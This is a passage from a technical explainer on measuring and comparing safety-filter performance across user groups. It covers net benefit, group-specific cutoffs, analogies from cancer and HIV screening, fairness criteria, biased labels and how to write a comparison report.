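Net benefit applies the decision threshold to a whole population. It is the share of messages that the filter correctly flags, minus the share that it wrongly flags, with the wrong flags weighted by the odds of the threshold. With T for sensitivity and F for the false positive rate,

net benefit = πT − (1 − π)F × *t*/(1 − *t*)

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposed calculating net benefit over a range of thresholds and comparing it with the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. Net benefit is measured in true positives, so a value of 0.07 is worth as much as finding 7 cases per 100 patients with no false alarms, as Vickers and colleagues explain.

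At a threshold of 5%, each false flag counts for 1/19 of a true one. Per 100,000 messages, the example filter makes 4,500 true flags and 950 false ones in group A, so its net benefit is 4,500 − 50 = 4,450, or 0.0445 per message. In group B, the net benefit is 90 − 53 = 37, or 0.0004 per message. At a threshold of 10%, each false flag counts for 1/9 of a true one. The filter's net benefit is still 0.0439 per message in group A, but in group B it is −0.0002, which is worse than having no filter.

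| Net benefit per 100,000 messages | *t* = 5% | *t* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: example filter | 4,450 | 4,394 |
| Group A: flag everything | 0 | −5,556 |
| Group B: example filter | 37 | −21 |
| Group B: flag everything | −5,158 | −11,000 |
| Either group: flag nothing | 0 | 0 |

A filter with a fixed cutoff beats having no filter only where its precision exceeds *t*, because net benefit is positive when the odds that a flag is correct (the ratio of true to false flags) are greater than *t*/(1 − *t*). The filter's precision is 83% in group A, far above both thresholds, and 8.3% in group B, between the two.

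Pauker and Kassirer's approach gives the same answer in terms of prevalence. They derived a "testing" threshold, below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and a "test-treatment" threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing. For the example filter, if running it costs nothing, the thresholds are prevalences of 0.06% and 34% when *t* is 5%, and 0.12% and 52% when *t* is 10%. Group B's prevalence of 0.1% is therefore above the testing threshold when *t* is 5% but below it when *t* is 10%.

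A negative net benefit is usually a reason to raise the cutoff before switching the filter off. Suppose a higher cutoff makes this filter perform like the alternative from the earlier comparison of vendors, which flags 80% of harmful messages and 0.2% of benign ones. At a threshold of 10%, net benefit per 100,000 messages would be:

| | Lower cutoff (90% and 1%) | Higher cutoff (80% and 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|
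| Group A | 4,394 | 3,979 |
| Group B | −21 | 58 |

Weighing missed harm against false alarms in the same way for both groups therefore leads to different cutoffs. The higher cutoff misses too much harm in group A, but in group B it makes the filter useful, whereas the lower cutoff is worse than having no filter.

These figures ignore the computing and the loss of privacy involved in scanning messages at all. Vickers and colleagues describe a way to account for these by subtracting from net benefit the reciprocal of the largest number of items on which a perfect test would be worth running to find one true case. A company that would scan no more than 2,000 messages to find one harmful one would subtract 0.0005, or 50 per 100,000 messages. At a threshold of 5%, the filter with the lower cutoff would then no longer be worth running in group B, and hardly anything would change in group A.

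The realistic alternative to ADNEX is to operate extensively on everyone. At the 10% threshold, the model has a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for that policy. That difference is equivalent to avoiding about 130 unnecessary extensive operations per 1,000 women without missing a cancer. The model also did better than both simple policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so the clinicians' disagreement doesn't affect the decision to use it.

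### Whether to divide by prevalence

Net benefit can't exceed prevalence, because even a perfect filter can only flag the harm that exists. The maximum is 0.05 in group A and 0.001 in group B. Some researchers therefore divide net benefit by prevalence, which makes the maximum 1 in every group. According to Van Calster and colleagues, data scientists and clinicians may find this standardized figure convenient for comparing populations, but decision scientists object that prevalence is an important part of a model's usefulness and that dividing by it makes the result harder to interpret.

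At a threshold of 5%, the standardized net benefit of the example filter is 0.89 in group A and 0.37 in group B. At 10%, it is 0.88 in group A and −0.21 in group B. Dividing by prevalence gives both groups the same maximum, but prevalence still affects the result because false flags outnumber true ones in group B. The filter's error rates are identical in both groups, so the lower value in group B does not mean that the filter detects harm less well there.

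The undivided figure is better for deciding where to spend money, because it measures how much harm a filter catches. At 5%, screening a message from group A does about 119 times as much good as screening one from group B. The standardized figure shows what share of the possible benefit a filter achieves in each group, which is useful for finding groups where a better filter would help proportionally most. Within one group, both figures give the same ranking of filters.

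### Cutoffs for women and men in bowel cancer screening

Bowel cancer programmes have had to set cutoffs for groups at different risk. Many use the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which measures haemoglobin, a sign of bleeding, in a stool sample. People whose level reaches the cutoff are invited for a colonoscopy. Men get bowel cancer more often than women, and women with it tend to have less haemoglobin in their samples.

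A single cutoff can therefore produce very different results for the two sexes. *Population-based colorectal cancer screening programmes using a faecal immunochemical test* describes the Basque programme, which used 20 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram (µg/g) for everyone. In that programme, 8.3% of men and 4.8% of women tested positive. The programme found cancer or an advanced precancerous growth in 4.4% of the men and 1.6% of the women.

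The Swedish region of Stockholm–Gotland has used thresholds of 40 µg/g for women and 80 µg/g for men since 2015. Ribbing Wilén and Blom (2023), in *Interval cancer after two rounds of a Swedish population-based screening program*, analysed about 309,000 tests from people in their sixties. They estimated sensitivity by comparing the cancers that screening found with those that doctors diagnosed within two years of a negative test. Sensitivity was 68% in women and 64% in men, a difference that chance could explain. With a threshold of 80 µg/g for both sexes, sensitivity would have been significantly lower in women.

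The programme's cutoffs left some differences between women and men. Only 4.9% of women with a positive test had cancer, compared with 6.8% of men. Cancers that appeared between screenings were also more common in men (10.9 per 10,000 people who had screened negative, compared with 6.7 in women). But bowel cancer is more common in men, and relative to how often each sex had it before screening began, these rates were almost the same.

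Finland tried different cutoffs for women and men, then dropped them. A 2019 pilot used 25 µg/g for women and 70 µg/g for men. According to *Sex variation in colorectal cancer mortality*, the pilot found cancer in 0.16% of women and 0.18% of men, with almost equal precision (6.4% and 6.6%). About 30,000 people were invited and 80% took part, so the pilot found only about 40 cancers, and the close match could partly be luck. Sarkeala (2024), in *Implementing a CRC screening program using sex-specific positivity cut-off*, reports that the 2020 pilot used lower cutoffs of 15 and 50 µg/g and found more advanced tumours with no change in precision.

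Since 2022, Finland's national colorectal cancer screening programme has used a cutoff of 25 µg/g for both sexes. The planners had enough colonoscopy capacity for about 5% of people tested, and modelled the age range, screening interval and cutoff together. About 3.9% of women and 6.1% of men now test positive, and colonoscopies find cancer in a similar share of the women and men who have them. Sarkeala concludes that screening men brings the greatest benefit and that women need better methods for detecting advanced tumours.

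| Programme | Cutoff, women / men (µg/g) | Roughly equal | Unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque Country | 20 / 20 | | Share testing positive, detection rate |
| Stockholm–Gotland | 40 / 80 | Share testing positive, sensitivity | Precision, later cancers per person |
| Finland, 2019 pilot | 25 / 70 | Cancer detection rate, precision | Detection of advanced tumours |
| Finland since 2022 | 25 / 25 | Share of colonoscopies finding cancer | Share testing positive |

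None of these programmes simply applied one decision threshold to a calibrated probability. That rule would tend to give men the lower cutoff, because cancer is more common among them. Stockholm–Gotland instead gave women the lower cutoff, to seek similar benefits for both sexes. The best cutoff also depends on more than one test result. In *Benefits of colorectal cancer screening using fecal immunochemical testing*, Harlass, Knudsen and colleagues (2025) used two models to simulate lifetimes of annual screening with 125 combinations of cutoffs by age. When they valued a year of healthy life at $100,000 for everyone, the best cutoffs were the same for both sexes or higher for men.

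The gains from tailoring were small. At the same cost as the current American cutoff of 20 µg/g, tailoring improved outcomes in only one of the models, by nine or ten hours of healthy life per person. Differences between countries are much larger. *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs* reports a sensitivity of 81.5% at 40 µg/g, the cutoff used in New Zealand, and 55.6% at 120 µg/g, the cutoff used in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

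Tailored cutoffs could matter more for safety filters than for bowel cancer screening because the differences in risk can be larger. Men in the Swedish region had bowel cancer about one and a half times as often as women of the same age, whereas harm is fifty times as common in group A as in group B.

### Why HIV programmes added a third test

HIV programmes respond to low prevalence by requiring more tests. The World Health Organization (WHO) wants at least 99% of HIV diagnoses to be correct, because a false diagnosis can mean unnecessary treatment for life. It used to advise countries with a prevalence of at least 5% to diagnose HIV after two consecutive reactive (positive) tests, and other countries to require three. WHO (2019) then urged countries to move to three as the share of people testing positive fell below 5%. *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (WHO, 2023) gives a broader recommendation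 of three tests in every country, regardless of prevalence.

The table comes from the modelling behind this advice, per 100,000 people tested.

| True positivity | False diagnoses, two tests | Precision, two tests | False diagnoses, three tests | Precision, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 99.6% | 0.9 | >99.9% |
| 5% | 45 | 99.1% | 0.9 | >99.9% |
| 1% | 47 | 95.4% | 1.0 | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 48 | 91.2% | 1.0 | 99.8% |

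The number of false diagnoses hardly changes with prevalence, like the example filter's number of false flags. The third test costs little because only people with two reactive results need it. In the model, it raises total costs by about 3% when positivity is 5% and by less than 0.5% when positivity is 1%. Adding it also increases missed infections from about 50 to about 60 among the 5,000 infected people in the 5% scenario.

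The relevant prevalence is the one among people who come for testing. In Malawi's projections for 2025, 8.4% of adults have HIV but only 1.5% of tests are positive, because most people with HIV already know their status. A company that removes confirmed offenders likewise needs the prevalence among its remaining users, which may be much lower than when it set the cutoff.

### A second classifier

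The same approach works for filters. Suppose every message the example filter flags goes to a second classifier, which flags 90% of harmful messages and 5% of benign ones. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the second keeps 81 of the 90 true flags in group B and about 50 of the 999 false ones. Precision rises from 0.08 to 0.62, while sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.81. The likelihood ratios multiply, so the combined ratio is 90 × 18 = 1,620, up from 90. The second classifier only has to examine about 1% of group B's messages, so it can be much slower and more expensive than the first.

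At a threshold of 10%, the second check raises net benefit in group B from −21 to 75 per 100,000 messages but lowers it in group A from 4,394 to 4,045. A third of the messages the check clears in group A are harmful, which is above the 10% threshold, so by the company's own standard they should stay flagged. The company could therefore reasonably run the second check in group B only.

Independence means that when the first classifier wrongly flags a benign message, the second is no more likely to flag it than any other benign message. Similar classifiers often won't meet this condition. Two classifiers trained on the same data or built on the same language model may both flag a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's murder scene. If the second classifier flagged half of the first one's false flags, precision in group B would be only 14%, even if its false positive rate over all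 benign messages was still 5%, and a second classifier identical to the first would add nothing. The classifiers can also miss the same harmful messages, which reduces the loss of sensitivity because the second then confirms more of the first one's true flags.

WHO recommends that countries study which products react falsely to the same samples before buying tests, and choose a combination that shares as few false reactions as possible. The equivalent for a filter is to measure the second classifier's false positive rate on benign messages that the first one flagged. Human reviewers can also serve as the second test, and their mistakes are more likely to differ from a classifier's.

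WHO also warns against "tiebreakers", where a third test decides if the first two disagree. In one study, tiebreakers caused 123 of 129 false-positive results. WHO's advice suits a programme that needs 99% precision, but a filter may need less. If a third classifier as good as the second rechecked the messages that the second cleared, sensitivity in group B would rise to 0.89 and precision would fall to 0.48. With independent errors and a threshold of 10%, net benefit would be 78, slightly higher than without the tiebreaker.

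### Access tiers

A company can also vet users before it looks at any message. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and the company offers Mythos only to organisations it has vetted. Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program and life scientists through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which also covers Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. Vetting addresses a problem that no message classifier can solve alone. In Anthropic's account, legitimate requests for high-risk security work differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and with what authorization.

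Suppose vetting admits 90% of legitimate applicants and 5% of malicious ones. Vetting then divides the odds of harm by 18. A request with a 10% chance of being harmful from an unvetted user would have a 0.6% chance from a vetted one. The company could use the same decision threshold for both groups and still flag the first request and pass the second. A false flag may also do more damage when it stops a day's work in a laboratory, which would justify a higher threshold for vetted users.

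However, vetted users may be able to do more damage. A laboratory has equipment that most people lack, and an attacker who steals an approved account gains access to everything the tier allows. If misuse in this group does more damage, *b* is larger too, and the threshold should fall. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and plans a system that would monitor prompts and responses that the customer stores. Monitoring gives the company another chance to catch malicious users who pass the vetting.

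### When a missed harm could be catastrophic

The formula for *t* is harder to use when nobody can estimate *b*, as with the catastrophic misuse of biology that Anthropic feared when it launched Fable 5. If preventing such a harm is worth a million false flags, *t* is one in a million. If it is worth either 1,000 or 100 million false flags, with only a 1% chance of the higher figure, the average is still about a million, and almost all of that average comes from the unlikely case.

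Prevalence is just as uncertain. Flagging is worthwhile when

prior odds × likelihood ratio × *b*/*c* > 1

With a likelihood ratio of 90 and *b*/*c* of a million, the left side is 9 if one request in 10 million is part of such an attempt, and 0.09 if one in a billion is. A company can't establish by labelling which of these rates is closer to the true one. Just to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, reviewers would have to check about 3 million random requests and find none that were part of an attempt.

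Even *c* is uncertain here. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. If false flags delay a treatment, the total harm could be far greater than some users' irritation.

The company that sells the model also makes many of the risk estimates. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of how Anthropic judged the chemical and biological risks of Mythos 5.1, calls for independent risk assessments and new evaluations. Independent work could narrow the range for *b*, though probably not to the eightfold range of thresholds that ADNEX's clinicians settled on.

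The calculation still helps with some decisions. If a retrained classifier catches as many dangerous requests as before and flags fewer benign ones, it is better for any values of *b* and *c*. Relaxing the filter is also easier to defend for questions about lab results than for virology, where dangerous requests are probably much more common. When a choice depends on the exact ratio, an honest report would give the range in which each option is best. In group B, for example, the original filter is better than both flagging nothing and flagging everything if catching one dangerous request is worth between 11 and 9,890 false flags.

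### Users who switch groups

If a classifier applies a higher cutoff to one group's messages, malicious users outside that group have a reason to pose as members of it, unlike people in a cancer screening programme. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers already disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

Suppose the company uses the lower cutoff in group A and the higher one in group B. A harmful message has a 10% chance of getting through in A and a 20% chance in B, so an attacker in A who can pass as a member of B doubles their chance of success. If the groups depend on language or on the country in an account's settings, switching groups may take only a minute.

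As attackers move to group B, they raise its prevalence and weaken the reason for its higher cutoff. With a decision threshold of 10%, the lower cutoff becomes better for B once its harmful messages rise from 100 to about 890 per 100,000, which would happen if about 16% of group A's harmful messages moved there. The company therefore needs to keep measuring prevalence in each group. Attackers benefit from the old cutoff until the company notices the change.

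Characteristics that are hard to fake, such as a verified employer or a long account history, are a safer basis for leniency. Malicious people who pass a company's vetting are likely to be unusually capable, so a low rate of harm among approved users is not enough to show that the tier is safe.

### Identical messages, different treatment

Separate cutoffs also mean that the company flags one person's message and passes an identical message from someone else. A raw score of 0.98 corresponds to a 72% chance of harm in group A and a 5% chance in group B, so at a decision threshold of 10%, the company flags only the message from group A. It can reply that it treats equal risks equally, but the difference in risk comes entirely from what other members of the group do. A benign user in group A has more messages blocked because of strangers who share a country or a language.

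Medicine offers only limited support for this practice. In cancer screening, the person who may have an unnecessary procedure is also the person whose life the test may save, so it makes sense to adapt the threshold to the patient's sex, age or wishes. The same is true of a flag that offers a crisis hotline, but a flag that blocks threats mainly protects people other than the sender, so the sender's preferences can't set the threshold. (Which kinds of equality a company owes its users is partly a question of fairness criteria.)

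Using a single cutoff for all groups may reduce total net benefit only slightly. If groups A and B send equal numbers of messages and *t* is 10%, the best single cutoff for the example filter is the lower one. Its total net benefit is 4,373 per 200,000 messages, under 2% less than the 4,452 from separate cutoffs. But the whole loss falls on group B, which gets 999 false flags instead of 200, while the filter catches 10 more harmful messages.

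WHO advises countries not to use two HIV tests for some populations and three for others at the same time. A uniform rule is easy to accept for HIV testing because the third test is cheap and misses few infections. The second classifier in the earlier example would miss a tenth of the harmful messages that the first one caught, so applying it to group A too would let through another 450 harmful messages per 100,000. A company that wants one rule for everyone would do better to look for a second classifier with higher sensitivity, or to base its rule on evidence about each account, such as past confirmed violations, instead of group membership.

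## Which measures can be equal across groups

Whether a company uses one cutoff or several, some measures will differ between groups with different prevalence. This became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk ratings were accurate about equally often for black and white defendants, and both claims were correct.

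### Precision against error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the dispute with an identity. It is the odds form of Bayes' rule, solved for the false positive rate F, with T for sensitivity:

F = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × T

If 5% of messages are harmful in group A and 0.1% are harmful in group B, a classifier with a precision of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 0.90 in both groups must have a false positive rate of 1.2% in group A and 0.02% in group B. If errors are independent, a benign user who sends 200 messages would have a 91% chance of at least one false flag in group A and a 4% chance in group B.

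A company could instead require equal precision and equal false positive rates, but then sensitivity has to differ. With precision at 0.80 and the false positive rate at 0.02% in both groups, a filter that catches 90% of the harm in group B could catch only 1.7% of it in group A. The example filter from earlier sections has the same error rates in both groups, and its precision is 83% in A and 8% in B. A filter can have equal precision, false positive rates and sensitivity across the groups only if it makes no false flags or catches no harm.

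The reoffending rates in the COMPAS data were much closer, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Even so, Chouldechova calculates that equalising false positive rates while keeping precision at 59% would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended. She suggests that letting precision differ may sometimes be better.

### Calibration against balanced scores

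*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that scores can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal prevalence or the available information allows perfect prediction. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that the average score of harmful items is the same in both groups, and that the average score of benign items is the same in both groups.

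The reason takes two lines of algebra. Let *h* be the average score of harmful items and *g* the average score of benign ones. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its prevalence, so π*h* + (1 − π)*g* = π, and therefore

*g* / (1 − *h*) = π / (1 − π)

If *g* and *h* are the same in both groups, the left side of the equation is too, so prevalence must be equal unless prediction is perfect (*h* = 1 and *g* = 0). The example filter flags 90% of harmful messages in both groups, but with correct probabilities for each group, their average score is 0.74 in group A and 0.07 in group B.

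Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction. They measure the approximation by absolute differences, which are not very informative when harm is rare. If harmful messages had an average score of 0.80 in both groups, benign ones would average about 0.011 in A and 0.0002 in B. The benign averages differ by only about one percentage point, but A's is more than fifty times B's.

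### One threshold, unequal false positive rates

Error rates can differ between groups even if a company judges every message by the same standard. Suppose messages are either routine, with a 0.01% chance of being harmful, or suspicious, with a 50% chance, and these probabilities are correct in both groups. The company flags any message with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, so it flags all suspicious messages and no routine ones. To give the usual prevalences, suppose about 10,000 of every 100,000 messages are suspicious in group A and about 180 in group B.

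Half the flags are wrong in each group, but the company wrongly flags about 5,000 of 95,000 benign messages in A (5.3%) and 90 of 99,900 in B (0.09%). The difference comes entirely from how many of each group's messages fall at each level of risk.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Only cases close to the threshold show whether a decision-maker applies the same standard to everyone, but error rates also include cases far from it. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example about police searches in which precision is also misleading. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of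 black drivers. These rates alone might suggest that officers search black drivers on weaker grounds, even though the threshold is the same.

In another of their examples, the police search 71% of one group and find contraband in 39% of those searches, compared with 64% and 44% for the other group. Given those figures, either group could have the lower search threshold. Simoiu and colleagues therefore built a statistical model to infer police thresholds, which nobody can observe directly. A company knows its own cutoffs, so it only has to check calibration near them in each group, as described earlier.

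The false positive rate can also fall without helping anybody. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that if police arrested many more low-risk people from one group and courts released them, that group's false positive rate would drop. Similarly, if group A's users sent another 95,000 harmless greetings that the filter never flagged, the group's false positive rate would halve, but the number of false flags would stay the same.

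### Equal errors or an equal standard

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argue for equal error rates, a criterion they call equalized odds. The criterion always allows a perfect classifier but rules out one that works well only for the majority. If a classifier is poor in one group, the criterion shifts the burden of poor classification from that group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. Chouldechova's analysis of penalties also supports equal error rates. If every flag brings the same penalty, the gap in average penalty between innocent members of two groups is proportional to the gap in their false positive rates.

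Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone. They use data from the COMPAS dispute to show the effect of equalising false positive rates instead. If a 25% risk of violent reoffending justified detention, equal false positive rates would require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The paper's text reverses these figures, which contradicts its conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a standard.) Courts would detain some white defendants whose risk was too low to justify it and release some black defendants whose risk was high enough to justify detention. If violent crime mostly stays within communities, black communities would bear most of the harm from those releases.

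They also deliberately made predictions for black defendants worse by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same score. False positive rates became equal once the AUROC for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. This weakens the claim that requiring equal error rates rewards companies for having better information, at least when a company equalises only the false positive rate.

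In the example with routine and suspicious messages, forcing equal false positive rates would be wasteful. Lowering group A's rate to 0.09% would mean letting through more than 98% of its suspicious messages, half of which are harmful. Raising group B's rate to 5.3% would mean flagging about 5,200 routine messages, of which probably at most one would be harmful. Benign users in group A would gain more from a filter that could separate harmful suspicious messages from harmless ones, which is the improvement Hardt and colleagues want to encourage. A gap in false positive rates is therefore a good reason to look for weaknesses in the filter, but not a sufficient reason to move the cutoffs.

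The case for a common threshold also has limits. It assumes that each type of error does the same harm in every group, and, as in cancer screening, it is most persuasive when the people who bear the false flags also benefit from the true ones. That may be true of scams within one language community. It also requires the company to use the information it has. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by postcode. The bank's scores could be calibrated for every racial group, and it could still deny loans to creditworthy people in poor areas. A filter that scored messages only by the sender's country would have the same flaw.

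People's views on whether accuracy should be equal across groups seem to depend on what they know about the groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate hypothetical cancer prediction systems for two racial groups. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they had no information about differences between the groups. When they learned that separate models for the two groups differed in accuracy, they often considered it fairer to preserve the difference. The researchers recruited through an engineering department, student residences and data science groups, so the general public may have different views.

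### Which complaint each measure answers

Since the measures can't all be equal, a company has to decide whose complaint it is trying to answer.

| Who complains | Measure to compare | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Benign users whose messages the filter blocks | False positive rate | Benign messages sent by the group |
| People accused because of a flag | Precision | Flagged messages sent by the group |
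| Victims the filter fails to protect | Sensitivity | Harmful messages aimed at the group |
| Reviewers who rely on the score | Calibration | Messages with similar scores, by group |

For victims, the relevant group is usually the people a message targets, not the people who sent it. A filter could catch the same share of harmful messages from every group of senders and still miss most of the abuse aimed at one minority.

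*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services and compared results by the group each comment was about. On a set of online comments, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 58.4% of the harmless comments and missed 1.8% of the hateful ones. Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, flagged only 3.3% of the harmless comments but missed 20.9% of the hateful ones. People who write about their own religion or sexuality would have more reason to complain about Google's service, and targets of abuse about Perspective. On another dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 comments about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

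### Equal flag rates

Some audits compare only flag rates. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) does this for Perspective and for services from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai. It uses demographic parity, which requires equal flag rates in both groups, and conditional statistical parity, which requires them only among items that share some legitimate characteristic. For the second measure, it uses comments that another classifier had judged negative towards the people mentioned. Most of the data were online comments grouped by the identity mentioned, such as heterosexual people compared with people of other orientations, so the results provide little evidence about differences between groups of commenters.

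OpenAI's service had the largest gaps. Its flag rates differed by 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. Google's service had very small gaps on both criteria and ranked as the fairest. All four services had their largest gaps for sexual orientation.

The interpretation of these gaps depends on prevalence. The flag rate is F + πJ, where F is the false positive rate, π is prevalence, and J is Youden's J (sensitivity minus F). If two groups have the same prevalence but different flag rates, the filter's error rates must differ between them. Equal flag rates don't prove that the error rates are equal, because a lower sensitivity can be offset by a higher false positive rate. At a prevalence of 10%, a filter with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 9.9% of messages, and so does a filter with a sensitivity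 of 45% and a false positive rate of 6%.

When prevalence differs between groups, equal error rates produce a gap in flag rates of J times the difference in prevalence. The example filter flags 5.4% of messages in group A and 1.1% in group B, so it fails demographic parity even though its error rates are the same for both groups. Equal flag rates would be a warning sign here. To match group A's rate, the company would have to flag about 4,360 more messages per 100,000 in group B, of which at most ten would be harmful.

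Achara and Chhabra's 13.2-point gap could therefore reflect bias, a difference in how many comments were toxic, or both. Hartmann and colleagues tested OpenAI's service on the comments where Google's service flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones. They measured a sensitivity of 74.4% and a false positive rate of 17.1%, so J was about 0.57. At those error rates, a 23-point difference in the percentage of toxic comments would produce the whole gap. The comments' labels could help identify the cause, since *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) shows that errors can be compared by group when comments have human labels for both identity and toxicity.

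Google's good result is also less reassuring than it looks, because its service flagged a much larger share of comments in the audit than the others did. A service that flags nearly everything can have only a small gap in flag rates between groups, and the lower J is, the less a difference in prevalence affects those rates. The audit's "Always Fair" baseline is an extreme case that flags half of all comments at random. Its J is therefore zero and it satisfies demographic parity at any prevalence, but it is useless as a filter.

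Conditional statistical parity corrects for differences in prevalence only to the extent that the chosen characteristic is a good proxy for harm. Negative sentiment, for example, is an imperfect proxy for toxicity because a comment can be negative about a group without being toxic. If the characteristic were the true label, the criterion would require equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates across groups.

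The ranking also depends on the cutoff. When the researchers raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, Perspective became fairer by their measures and Google's service became less fair.

### When the labels are biased

Even the measured prevalence may be wrong. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found that markers of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect, which suggests that some of the bias came from the labelling. Also in 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

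Suppose 2% of messages are harmful in both standard English and a dialect. Annotators label the standard English messages correctly, but in the dialect they also mark 2,000 harmless messages per 100,000 as harmful. A filter trained on these labels flags 90% of the messages labelled harmful and 1% of the others.

| | Standard English | Dialect, according to the labels | Dialect, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
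| Prevalence | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Precision | 65% | 79% | 39% |

An evaluator using the labels would find equal error rates and higher precision for dialect speakers. But harmless dialect messages are actually flagged nearly three times as often as harmless standard ones, and most flags on dialect messages are wrong. Checking calibration doesn't reveal this, because a score fitted to the labels will agree with them. Flag rates differ (4.6% for dialect speakers and 2.8% for others), but the labels show harm to be twice as prevalent among dialect speakers, which appears to justify the gap. No metric calculated from these labels can reveal the error, because the labels contain the same error as the filter.

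New labels can reveal errors in the original ones. If reviewers who know the dialect re-examined 200 of the dialect messages labelled harmful, they would find about 100 harmless (50%, with a 95% interval of 43% to 57%). They should also check messages labelled harmless, in case the first annotators missed threats phrased in dialect. The choice of reviewers matters. A 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, also described in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-black language that way.

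Corrected labels are useful for training too, though the evidence is mixed. In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021), training only on clean labels gave less bias than any method that used the biased labels, as measured by whether harmless comments about a group score higher than other harmless comments. But fine-tuned models did best on two measures based on AUROC.

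Another approach is to test the filter on matched texts, which have the same meaning but different wording. Prevalence is then equal, so any gap in flag rates must come from the filter's response to the wording. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, used a language model to rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless image requests in five English dialects. An open-source filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but 8.0% in Jamaican English.

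OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged almost no harmless requests in any dialect, but it caught only 30.0% of the harmful ones in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Measuring only false positives would not have revealed these low detection rates or the differences between dialects.

To check whether unfamiliar text alone was responsible, the researchers added typing errors to the standard requests until these shifted a language model's numerical representation of the text as far as the dialect did. The errors barely changed NSFW-T's false positive rate, so the filter was reacting to something more specific than unusual spelling. However, native speakers didn't write or check the dialect versions, and real dialect may affect filters differently.

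Hartmann and colleagues used a simpler kind of matching, swapping only the words for a group. The services mostly gave higher hate scores to sentences about minorities, and the effect was most consistent for LGBTQIA+ people. A company can also give matched pairs to its annotators, sending the two versions to different people. If annotators call the dialect version harmful more often, the labels need correcting before anyone uses them to compare groups.

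## Writing and checking a comparison report

Even with sound labels, a comparison misleads if readers can't tell which harm, unit and population each number describes. A full report should first define the harm and explain what happens when the filter flags something, then show how common the harm is in each group, and then how well the filter works.

The table shows such a report for groups A and B, with made-up entries. The 95% intervals assume that reviewers labelled random samples of 10,000 messages from group A and 100,000 from group B.

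| Item | Group A (illustrative) | Group B (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm and unit | Threat of violence, per message | Same |
| 2. Action after a flag | Moderator reviews the message | Same |
| 3. Prevalence | 5.0% (4.6–5.4%) | 0.10% (0.08–0.12%) |
| 4. Sensitivity | 0.90 (0.87–0.92) | 0.90 (0.83–0.94) |
| – blatant threats | 0.95 (0.92–0.97) | 0.95 (0.89–0.98) |
| – veiled threats | 0.60 (0.48–0.71) | 0.57 (0.33–0.79) |
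| False positive rate | 1.0% (0.8–1.2%) | 1.0% (0.9–1.1%) |
| – clearly benign messages | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| – borderline benign messages | 10% | 10% |
| 5. Precision at the group's prevalence | 83% (79–86%) | 8% (7–10%) |
| 6. Observed-to-expected ratio of the scores | 1.23 (1.13–1.34) | 0.10 (0.08–0.12) |
| 7. Net benefit per 100,000 messages, at thresholds of 5% and 10% | 4,450 and 4,394 | 37 and −21 |
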